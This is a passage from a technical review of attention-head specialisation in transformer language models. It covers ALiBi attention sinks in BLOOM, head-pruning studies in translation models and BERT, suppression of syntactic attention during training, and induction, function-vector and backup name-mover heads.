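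This supports part of what Gu and colleagues believed about their deposit head, namely that rotary training favours some rotation speeds over others. It doesn't support the idea of one dominant head, because the large entries are spread across many heads, with a few in each. Size alone also doesn't identify the entries that matter. In OLMo-2, Bayram zeroed the 16 entries with the largest query weights in each of the 30 heads, and recall stayed perfect. Bayram ranked entries by their learned weights, while Jin and colleagues ranked them by the numbers those weights produce, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

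### Why heads attend to the first token

The evidence on ALiBi comes mainly from BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) measured how much of each head's attention goes to the first token in four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Most heads gave that token either very little of their attention or more than 80 per cent. Depending on the model, 31 to 44 per cent of heads gave it more than half.

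In the models with 16 heads per layer, numbered from 0, these heads cluster at numbers 9 to 15. In those with 32, they cluster from 20 or 21 to 30. Heads at each of these numbers show the behaviour in more than half of the layers, and at some numbers in as many as 94 per cent.

Researchers call a token that draws attention in this way an attention sink. The usual explanation starts from softmax, which forces a head's weights to sum to one. A head that detects apostrophes finds no match in a text without any, but it can't give every token a weight of zero. If it spread its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, it would add the average of 1,000 irrelevant value vectors to the representation. It can avoid this by learning a high logit for one token whose value vector is small. With a logit of 10 for the first token and 0 for the other 999, the first token receives 96 per cent of the weight and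 the head contributes almost nothing.

The first token is a convenient attention sink because the causal mask lets every later token attend to it. Gemma's apostrophe head attends to the opening marker when it has no apostrophe to act on. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* gives a related account, in which sinks keep the layers from mixing tokens too much.

Sinks also appear under other encodings, as they should if softmax is the cause. Schallon cites research that found first-token sinks in more than 70 per cent of heads, and other work that found them under standard RoPE and, in a two-anchor form, under absolute encoding. Schallon also cites a change to softmax that relaxes the requirement for the weights to sum to one, after which models no longer need sinks. So a large group of heads that all attend to the first token is not a module for reading it.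 Many of them may be idle, and others may respond only to something that the test prompt didn't contain. Schallon reports that the classification hardly changes from one prompt to another, but a head with a rare trigger could look idle on all of them.

### BLOOM's sinking heads have the flattest slopes

Softmax explains why there are sinks but not why BLOOM's occupy a fixed band of head numbers. Schallon attributes the band to ALiBi, on the grounds that these heads have the steepest distance penalties. By the formula in the same paper, they have some of the flattest. With H heads per layer, the slope of head h is 2^(−8(h+1)/H), which gets smaller as h increases. For BLOOM's 16-head models it gives:

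| Head | Slope | Penalty at distance 10 | At distance 100 | At distance 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 71 | 354 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 18 | 88 |
| 9 (start of the band) | 0.031 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 16 |
| 12 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 15 (end of the band) | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |

Schallon also suggests that the first token gets the most attention because its own penalty is zero. Its bias in BLOOM's code is zero, but the bias grows with each later position, so ALiBi favours the first token least. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code adds the slope times the key's position instead of subtracting the slope times the distance. For a given query, the two versions differ by the same constant for every key, so softmax produces the same attention weights.

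The more likely explanation, the opposite of Schallon's, is that flat heads sink on the first token because they are the ones that can still attend to it. At 500 tokens into a text, a head with a slope of 0.71 applies a penalty of 354 to the first token, which is too large for any learned preference to overcome, while a head with a slope of 0.004 applies a penalty of only 2. When steep heads have nothing useful to attend to, they presumably attend to a nearby token or the current one, which Schallon's measure would count as healthy.

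The slopes at which the band starts support this reading. The band starts at head 9 in the 16-head models (slope 0.031) and at head 20 or 21 in the 32-head models (slope 0.026 or 0.022). These slopes are similar, so a head's slope predicts its behaviour better than its number does. The slope doesn't fully predict the behaviour, though, since head 31, the flattest in the 32-head models, lies just outside the band.

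### Resetting the heads

Schallon regards the sinking heads as wasted capacity and tried to bring them back into use in the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model. Schallon replaced each head's query, key and value matrices with random ones and set its output to zero so that the reset wouldn't disturb the rest of the network, then trained only the reset heads. This was done for 108 heads in the band and afterwards for 39 others.

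The attention patterns changed almost completely. By Schallon's criteria, 242 of the model's 384 heads were healthy at the start and 379 at the end. Training the sinking heads without resetting them had not revived any of them.

It is less clear that the model improved. Perplexity fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text, but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on twelve held-out prompts, which included prose, code and several languages. Schallon interprets this rise as specialisation in the new text rather than a loss of ability, and a second experiment partly supports that interpretation. A model with reset heads, trained on general web text, improved on other web text, from 32.42 to 29.30, but it also did worse on the twelve prompts, at 29.59.

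One would expect any further training of 300 million parameters to improve results on familiar material, whether or not the heads had been idle. When Schallon also reset a column of 18 heads, 14 of them healthy, training perplexity fell further, to 13.90 after one pass through the text. If resetting healthy heads helps as well, the gain can't be due only to reviving dead ones. To isolate the effect of reviving dead heads, one would have to give the same heads the same training without the reset and compare perplexity on varied text.

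The experiment is more informative about ALiBi. The reset didn't change the slopes, but nearly all the heads stopped acting as sinks. A flat slope therefore allows a head to become a sink but doesn't make it one. The retraining was short, however, and full pretraining might have turned many of the heads back into sinks.

### Steep heads can't see far

Schröder and colleagues found that ALiBi heads with steep slopes give distant tokens no attention at all. In the number formats these models use, the exponential in softmax rounds to zero once the logit falls below roughly −90. If the content match is zero, BLOOM's steepest head reaches that point for tokens 124 positions away, while its flattest head reaches it at 22,358, far beyond the 2,048-token training window. The researchers confirmed the effect in BLOOM and two other ALiBi models.

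The rounding itself seems harmless. Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million parameters in which they capped the penalty to prevent exact zeros, and performance didn't change. A steep head gives distant tokens almost no weight long before their weights round to zero. A penalty of 7 at a distance of ten tokens already divides a token's weight by more than a thousand.

The spread of slopes matters much more. Removing either the steepest or the flattest heads left the same small models almost unable to retrieve a passphrase. The researchers conclude that flat heads act as retrieval heads, whose weak penalty lets them retrieve over long distances, and that retrieval also needs local heads. Training without steep slopes had a similar but milder effect. On a test that hid one code in a long document, retrieval within the training window scored 0.65 out of 1 with the standard slopes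 and 0.46 with only flat ones, averaged over five seeds.

This makes it risky to dismiss BLOOM's sinking heads as dead. They have the same flat slopes as the heads that retrieval depends on in the smaller models. Some of them may be retrieval heads that attend to the first token until the model needs information from further back. Repeating Schallon's measurement on prompts that contain a hidden passphrase would show whether these heads shift their attention to it.

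### Roles by design and roles by training

These results don't fit a simple contrast in which multiplicative encodings concentrate positional work and additive ones scatter it. Gu and colleagues found scattered positional work with ALiBi, but in a network that had done poorly on the distance task. In ALiBi language models that perform well, we can tell from a head's number how far it can attend, without running an ablation. The arrangement is the same in every layer, and the band of sinking heads appears in models that differ more than tenfold in size.

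In a rotary model, training alone determines which heads become positional and which become symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues suggest that designers might build positional or symbolic behaviour into selected heads. ALiBi, introduced in 2021, already does something close to this.

The difference affects how much one can learn from retraining. If a previous-token head returned in every run of a rotary model, that would be evidence of a training bias. In an ALiBi model, head 0 will favour nearby tokens in every run, whether or not this is useful, because Press and colleagues built that preference into the architecture.

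Fixing a head's range still leaves most of its function undetermined. BLOOM's 1.7-billion-parameter model has a head in each of its 24 layers that attends only to the last few tokens, and these 24 heads may extract quite different information from those tokens. The flat heads are even less constrained. After a few passes through Schallon's training data, over a hundred of them shifted from attending mainly to the first token to attending to the rest of the text, although their slopes had not changed.

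## Pruned translation models and syntactic heads in BERT

Researchers were debating specialised heads before rotary encoding existed. In 2019, two groups reported that trained translation models could lose many of their attention heads and still translate well. These models used additive absolute position vectors, yet a few of their heads had recognisable roles and mattered much more than the others. Later researchers prevented specialised heads from forming during training, which can show whether a model needs them to learn.

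### Thirty-eight heads removed

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained models to translate English into Russian, German or French. Each model had an encoder, which processes the English sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. The encoder had 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. To estimate each head's contribution, the researchers traced the score of each translated word back through the network. A few heads in each layer contributed far more than the rest, and these had three main roles.

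A head counted as positional if it gave its largest weight to the same neighbouring position, either the previous token or the next one, at least 90 per cent of the time. It counted as syntactic if it linked words in a grammatical relation, such as verb and subject, clearly more often than a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance for that relation. In every model, the most important head in the first layer attended mainly to the rarest words in the sentence.

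Because grammar and position overlap, heads need to be compared with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. In film subtitles, this rule links 80 per cent of adjectives to their nouns, and the best head links 81. For verbs and their subjects, the rule gets 45 per cent and the best head 77. On a standard collection of translated text, the best head led by only 45 to 35 for verbs and subjects. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model needs to attend more to the subject in subtitles because they contain many more first- and second-person sentences, and Russian verbs change with the person. If so, the training data affects how sharply a head specialises. But the subtitle sentences were also shorter, and the subtitle model had more than twice as much training data, which might also explain its larger lead.

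To find out whether the other heads mattered, the researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate, g, and trained the model to keep as few gates open as possible. Simply counting the open gates gives training nothing to work with, because the count stays the same when a gate moves from 0.6 to 0.5. They therefore drew each gate at random from an adjustable distribution that can produce exactly 0 or exactly 1, and minimised

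translation loss + λ Σₕ P(gₕ ≠ 0)

The second term is the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly as the distributions change. A larger λ removes more heads. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. The method resembles the masks of Csordás and colleagues, but they froze the network's weights. Here only the decoder stayed fixed, and the encoder's weights kept training during pruning.

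Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score by 0.15 points, from about 30. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. On subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered the score by 0.25 points. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed, and a subtitle model with 17 heads still had every role the researchers had identified.

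With fewer heads than that, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The remaining heads could take on the functions of the pruned heads because their weights were still changing. The ten remaining heads therefore show how few the encoder needs after retraining, but the original encoder may have used many more.

### One head per layer

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. They used a larger English–French model, with 16 heads per layer, and a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they zeroed the translation encoder's 96 heads one at a time, only eight removals changed BLEU significantly, and four of those raised it. The most harmful removal lowered BLEU by 0.53 points, from 36.05. At the significance level they used, one of the eight changes could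 easily be due to chance.

They then reduced one layer at a time to its single best head and left the other layers intact. The table shows the change in BLEU for the translation model's three kinds of attention: within the English sentence, from the translation to the English sentence, and within the translation.

| Kind of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
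| Within the English | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Translation to English | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
| Within the translation | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

In BERT, no layer lost more than about one percentage point of accuracy, and none of the changes was significant. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the best head using the same data they scored it on. When they chose it on separate data, half of the translation model's layers got significantly worse, but none of BERT's did.

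The exception in the table is the decoder's last layer of attention to the English sentence. Translation depends heavily on this layer, but no single head in it comes close to being enough on its own. So a function can be essential to a model without being concentrated in one head.

The effects of pruning single layers also can't be added up to predict the effect of pruning the whole network. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from all layers together, starting with those to which the loss was least sensitive, they could remove about 20 per cent from the translation model and 40 per cent from BERT before performance fell noticeably. Beyond that, it dropped sharply. Evidently, many heads had seemed dispensable when removed one at a time only because other heads could compensate, as in Bayram's retrieval experiments.

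Retraining seems to make a large difference. With only 20 per cent of its encoder heads left, the English–French model scored around 30, about six points below its original score. Voita and colleagues removed nearly the same share of encoder heads and lost 0.15 points. The models differ in size and language, but the gap suggests that Voita and colleagues' pruning worked largely because the remaining heads learned new functions during retraining.

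Michel and colleagues also looked at when heads become unequal by repeating the joint removal after successive passes through a smaller German–English model's training data. After the first two passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40 per cent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 per cent of the BLEU score.

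So the inequality between heads develops fairly early in training. This fits the idea that heads compete, but the experiment measures only how unevenly importance is spread. It doesn't track individual heads, so it can't show whether the ones that became important had an advantage in their random initial weights. Also, a model that has barely learned to translate has few functions to concentrate in particular heads.

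### Specialists or leftovers

Easy pruning has two plausible explanations. Training may have produced a few specialised heads that account for most of the model's performance. Or the designers may have supplied more heads than the task needed, so that training left many unused and the heads that survive pruning are the ones it happened to use. Both explanations predict that most heads can be removed and that the rest matter. Even in the mathematical model from *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), where heads do specialise, the number of removable heads is roughly the total number of heads minus the number of features to be learned.

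The roles found by Voita and colleagues favour the first explanation a little, since heads that were merely left over needn't have recognisable patterns. But a head's pattern shows where it gets its information, not whether the network can use that information for more than one purpose. Michel and colleagues found that the heads that mattered most on one dataset tended to matter most on another, noisier one. This makes it less likely that the heads' importance was a fluke of the test set, but both datasets tested the same task, so the result isn't evidence that the network reuses heads for different purposes.

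Heads that are useless in a finished model may still have been useful during training. Voita and colleagues pruned a model from 144 heads of all kinds to 36, and it scored 29.06. A model with the same arrangement of 36 heads, trained from random weights, scored 28.56. Extra heads may improve the chances of finding a good starting point during training, as the apparently unnecessary rotary heads may have done in Gu and colleagues' hybrid models. However, the pruned model started from a fully trained one, so it probably had more training in total.

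### Pruning current language models

More recent work confirms that language models have spare heads, but which heads are spare varies with the input. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each question in a multiple-choice exam, they zeroed the heads that seemed inactive on that question. On average, they could zero more than 12 per cent of heads and keep accuracy within 1 per cent of the original.

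A small output was the most reliable sign of an inactive head. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the redundancy to heads that concentrate their attention on the first token, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that looking only for this pattern misses some inactive heads. They also cite a head in Llama 2 whose importance can depend on whether the text comes from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for computer code. Such a head would look like a leftover in a test that used only encyclopaedia articles.

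The choice of test matters just as much when heads are removed permanently. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly. This improvement is less surprising than it seems, because Chowdhury used the same benchmark to choose which heads to remove. But the number of memorised passages the model could reproduce word for word fell by 91.5 per cent, so the removed heads were not all redundant.

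Some single heads are still indispensable. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) reports that removing one head often leaves a model's accuracy on mathematics problems unchanged or even raises it, but that removing a particular first-layer head reduces performance almost to zero. This resembles the deposit head, although a loss that severe may mean the whole model has broken down. Unless the model can still do some other task without the head, the result doesn't show what the head does.

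Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, updated the gating method for Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. They froze the model so that the remaining heads could not take on new functions, then trained only the gates, once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. A head whose gate stays open both times helps the task, one whose gate stays closed both times interferes with it, and one whose gate follows the pressure is irrelevant.

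On a set of syntax problems, 63 per cent of heads were irrelevant by this measure. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times on each model, and different heads helped in different runs. Only about 1 per cent of heads helped every time, while about 70 per cent helped at least once. The results were more consistent for mathematics, where 18 to 38 per cent of heads helped every time.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. They call this low modularity. But a model with two interchangeable copies of a module would produce a similar result, because one run could keep the first copy and another run the second. Training does produce such duplicates, as in the networks of Csordás and colleagues, which learned addition twice. Nam and colleagues also found that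 more than half of the heads interfered with the syntax task in at least one run, which is harder to reconcile with modularity.

Groups of heads came closer to passing the reuse test. Nam and colleagues trained gates to stop a model from inferring a task from examples while preserving its ability to follow written instructions, and then did the reverse. They used five simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, and tested the gates on a sixth. The ability they targeted collapsed on the new task too, so the tasks must have shared some of the necessary heads. The ability they tried to preserve survived well in only about half the cases, so the two groups of heads were only partly separate.

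### Preventing syntactic attention

Removing a head from a trained network can do damage even if the network never needed that head to learn. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) suggest that a structure might develop early and then become vestigial, like a human tailbone. If other parts of the network have adapted to it, deleting it will still cause errors. Chen and colleagues therefore changed how much BERT's heads could specialise in grammar while the model was learning.

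Their measure starts from a grammatical analysis in which nearly every word has a parent, the word it depends on. In "small dogs bark", "dogs" is the parent of "small". For each word, a head's guess is the other word with which it shares the largest attention weight, in either direction. For each grammatical relation, the researchers picked the head with the most correct guesses from BERT's 144. The unlabelled attachment score, or UAS, is then

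UAS = words whose parent the chosen head finds / all words with a parent

At around 20,000 steps of ordinary training, UAS jumped and the model's loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the model improved abruptly on BLiMP, which tests whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) repeats this set-up with datasets of different sizes and also finds that UAS rises and then levels off.

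To control the specialisation, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

word-prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of a word and its parent. For each pair, γ adds the largest attention weight from i to j in any head to the largest from j to i. A positive λ discourages syntactic attention, and a negative λ encourages it. Because γ uses only the largest weight in each direction, it mainly targets specialised heads. One head that gives a parent 0.9 of its attention adds 0.9 to the sum, while nine heads that each give it 0.1 add only 0.1 in total.

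The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. Lower loss is better. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. Random guessing on BLiMP would score 0.5.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100k | Loss, 300k | GLUE, 100k | GLUE, 300k | BLiMP, 100k | BLiMP, 300k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
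| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The models without syntactic attention nearly caught up on general language understanding (GLUE) but not on grammar (BLiMP). So BERT can learn most of what GLUE requires without specialised syntactic heads, but for grammar these models learned nothing else that worked as well. The gap in BLiMP scores was statistically significant at 100,000 steps, and by 300,000 it was wider but noisier.

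Encouraging syntactic attention made the models much worse at predicting words, with little or no gain in grammar, so more specialisation was clearly not better. But a model under permanent pressure has to sacrifice some accuracy to satisfy the extra term, so the pressure itself may have caused part of the damage in both permanent conditions.

The short suppression avoids this problem because after 3,000 steps those models had the same objective as the ordinary ones. Their syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly once the suppression ended. Their loss was slightly lower than that of the ordinary models at 100,000 steps but equal at 300,000, so the brief suppression sped up learning without improving the final model. It also shows that the training bias is strong, because the specialised heads formed as soon as the suppression ended.

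That changed when the suppression lasted longer. At around 6,000 steps, the suppressed models began to improve using a different strategy, which seems to rely more on distant words. Models whose suppression ended at about that point did worst on every measure, and those whose suppression ended later never showed the jump in UAS. Early training can therefore determine which of two solutions a network learns, even when the other would have performed better.

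If a model is worse after suppression, its learning needed the specialised heads or something closely tied to them. The closest alternative is attention to nearby words. Parents are often next to their dependants, so the extra term also penalises ordinary positional heads. UAS has the same weakness because, unlike the measure Voita and colleagues used, it doesn't subtract the score that a fixed distance would achieve. Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed models no longer gave most of their attention to the nearest words, so the loss of grammar may partly reflect the loss of local attention. A control could penalise attention between unrelated words at the same distances. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention may affect something related to syntactic attention, but they expect it to be a similar structure.

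They also compared 25 ordinary BERT models that differed only in their seeds, and found no correlation between UAS and either loss or BLiMP. This may still be compatible with the suppression results, because a model might need only a certain minimum of syntactic attention. If all 25 had passed that minimum, the remaining differences in UAS wouldn't affect loss or BLiMP scores.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied the same kind of penalty to small GPT-2 models, which generate text from left to right. Suppression again lowered both UAS and BLiMP scores, but it tended to improve the models' predictions of how long people take to read each word. Whether specialised heads are useful therefore depends on what the model is for. When Aoyama and Wilcox removed single heads from trained models, they found no reliable link between how specialised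 a head was and how its removal affected the reading-time predictions. In their view, specialised heads change what the model learns afterwards, and removing the heads after training can't undo that.

### A grammatical function that changes heads

Even if specialised heads are necessary for learning grammar, the heads that first learn a function may not be the ones that perform it at the end of training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia models. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearest noun is singular.

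The one-billion-parameter model got 99 per cent of these pairs right after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. At that point, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the position of the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. None of the ten seeds of a smaller Pythia model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. Performance was already high before these changes, so the model could evidently do the task with either arrangement.

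Yao and colleagues measured the layer-13 head's importance by its effect on the agreement gap, the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong verbs. Replacing the head's output with its average reduced the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, a loss of 67 per cent. Replacing it with the head's output for the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural moved the gap 68 per cent of the way to its value for that other sentence. The head therefore carries most of the information about number, and it does so through a single direction in its output.

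This head comes closer to the working definition of a module than the deposit head does. It has an identifiable function, and together with 18 feed-forward neurons it accounts for most of the agreement gap in several other sentence structures and in Wikipedia text. But adding an adverb made this circuit fail, and all these tests concern the same kind of agreement. A stronger test of reuse would remove the head and check whether the model can still match "themselves" to a plural noun.

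There is some reason to expect it to struggle. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found that agreement between subjects and verbs, between pronouns and their nouns, and between determiners and nouns depends on overlapping units in seven language models. They studied individual units rather than heads, so the models may share a representation of number even if different heads carry it to different words.

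## Induction heads, name-mover heads and their backups

A head that handles subject–verb agreement may have no wider use, because the task is narrow. Induction heads have a more general function, which is to continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. Researchers have studied them so often that Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters of their survey. Work on these heads, and on a circuit that picks out names, has produced some of the best evidence that models reuse heads. It has also revealed backup heads, which make single-head ablation much harder to interpret.

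### Continuing a repeated pattern

If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again a few lines later, an induction head at the second "Mrs" attends to "Dursley", the token that followed the first "Mrs", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. This example treats each word as one token. For any two tokens A and B, the rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B].

The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Its query at the second "Mrs" has to match a token that came after "Mrs", but the vector for "Dursley" starts out with no information about the token before it. The previous-token head adds this by copying information about each token into the next token's vector. The induction head can then form a key at "Dursley" that matches its query.

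*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) identified induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head can't meet these criteria by having memorised common word pairs.

The researchers then compared the appearance of these heads with in-context learning, measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this advantage rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. The models also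 got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", as expected if induction heads had caused the change.

Models with a single layer developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. To test whether the missing previous-token head was responsible, Olsson and colleagues let every head blend each token's key with the key before it:

new kⱼ = σkⱼ + (1 − σ)kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own σ, between 0 and 1. The blend performs the function of a previous-token head without needing a second layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

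In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest models. They acknowledged that a broader change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement in in-context learning.

### Several heads where one would do

A model usually has more than one induction head, although the rule seems to require only one. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigated why, using a two-layer transformer with eight heads in the second layer. Each sequence showed two labelled images and then a third image from one of the same two classes, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to look them up. Its accuracy stayed at 50 per cent for a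 while, as it guessed between the two labels, and then jumped to 99.99 per cent.

All eight second-layer heads acted as induction heads to some extent. Removing head 3, the strongest, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head hardly changed it. When the researchers kept head 3 and removed the other seven, accuracy was still about 98 per cent. Head 3 was therefore nearly sufficient by itself, and so were the other seven together.

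The researchers also trained the network again with all but one second-layer head switched off from the start. Every head learned the task alone, but more slowly than the full set did. Head 3 was the fastest, which fits the idea of a race between heads. But in the full network the other heads went on to learn the same job, contrary to what Gu and colleagues' winner-takes-all account would predict. Head 1 became the second-strongest induction head there, even though it was among the slower heads when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that head 3 may have helped it to learn.

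The three previous-token heads, all in the first layer, were redundant too. Each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads, and no induction head depended on one particular previous-token head.

To explain the sudden jump in accuracy, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the computation in their finished state throughout training and observed how the rest developed. They identified three parts that slow one another's development: passing on information about the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, with a target of 1 for their product. The loss is ½(1 − abc)², and its gradient with respect to a is −(1 − abc)bc. When all three strengths are 0.1, the gradient's magnitude is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and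 a is still 0.1, it is 0.9, so a grows about 90 times as fast.

These parts don't correspond neatly to heads, since matching and copying both happen in the induction head. But they respond to different features of the data, as more image classes slowed the matching and more labels slowed the copying. The parts of a head can therefore be more separable from each other, in this sense, than the head is from its neighbours.

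### Heads that change their job

In-context learning can also mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads as possible explanations for this ability in 12 language models. The outputs of function-vector heads carry a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite".

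To find function-vector heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output over intact prompts for that task. If the correct answer became more probable, the head must have supplied information about the task.

The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score overlapped little with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and in seven models not at all. But the function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on new examples fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing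 random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

Induction heads, however, mattered more than function-vector heads on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This held in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the lead shrank in larger models. The two teams had largely been explaining different abilities that both called in-context learning.

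Seven of the models were from the Pythia family, so Yin and Steinhardt could follow those models' heads through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their new role developed. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. These heads stayed important while their function changed, whereas in Yao and colleagues' study of agreement, a function moved from one head to another.

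Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector role. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because they split their attention between the two. Against this, Yin and Steinhardt point out that function-vector heads with low induction scores are important too. This shows that the function-vector role doesn't depend on induction, but not that any given head has stopped doing induction. Removing the converted heads and testing the model on repeated random tokens would be a more direct check.

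### Finding the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a longer computation through GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads that adds position vectors to its input. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

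The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured the effect on selected later heads or on the final logits. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads, which in effect finds the name that occurs only once:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both pass on where the first "John" stands.
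2. At the end of the sentence, four inhibition heads pick up this information and change the queries of the name-mover heads so that they avoid "John".
3. Three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers do the reverse, lowering the logits of the names they attend to, perhaps to limit the cost of confident mistakes.

In this circuit, the induction heads attend as usual to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, but the model uses their output as a pointer to "John" rather than as a prediction of the next word. Whether they have one job or two depends on whether we describe the operation or its purpose.

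Wang and colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to predict a weakness. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names occurred twice, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the model did so only 0.4 per cent of the time. "Recipient finder" would therefore be a poor name for the circuit, even though it finds the recipient in nearly all the sentences used to discover it.

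When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the name. The researchers selected the eight most influential of these as backup name movers. Four behaved much like the originals even before the removal. Two copied both names about equally, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

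The list of 26 heads is still incomplete. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's margin when all other heads were replaced by averages. But the effect of removing certain sets of heads differed between the circuit and the full model by up to 3.09 logits. The full model must have had other ways to make up for the loss.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. The evidence is against this as a general explanation, because redundancy can form without dropout and dropout doesn't guarantee it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers compensate for a missing attention layer even in language models trained without dropout. Singh and colleagues' redundant induction heads also formed without it. Gu and colleagues did use dropout, but their deposit head had no effective backup.

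### How a backup hides the damage

Ablating a single head can miss much of what it contributes. In an invented example, head A adds 2.0 to the margin between the right and wrong answers, and the rest of the model adds 1.0. Head B adds only 0.2 while A is working, but 1.6 once A is ablated.

| Heads removed | From A | From B | From the rest | Margin | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | – |
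| A | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

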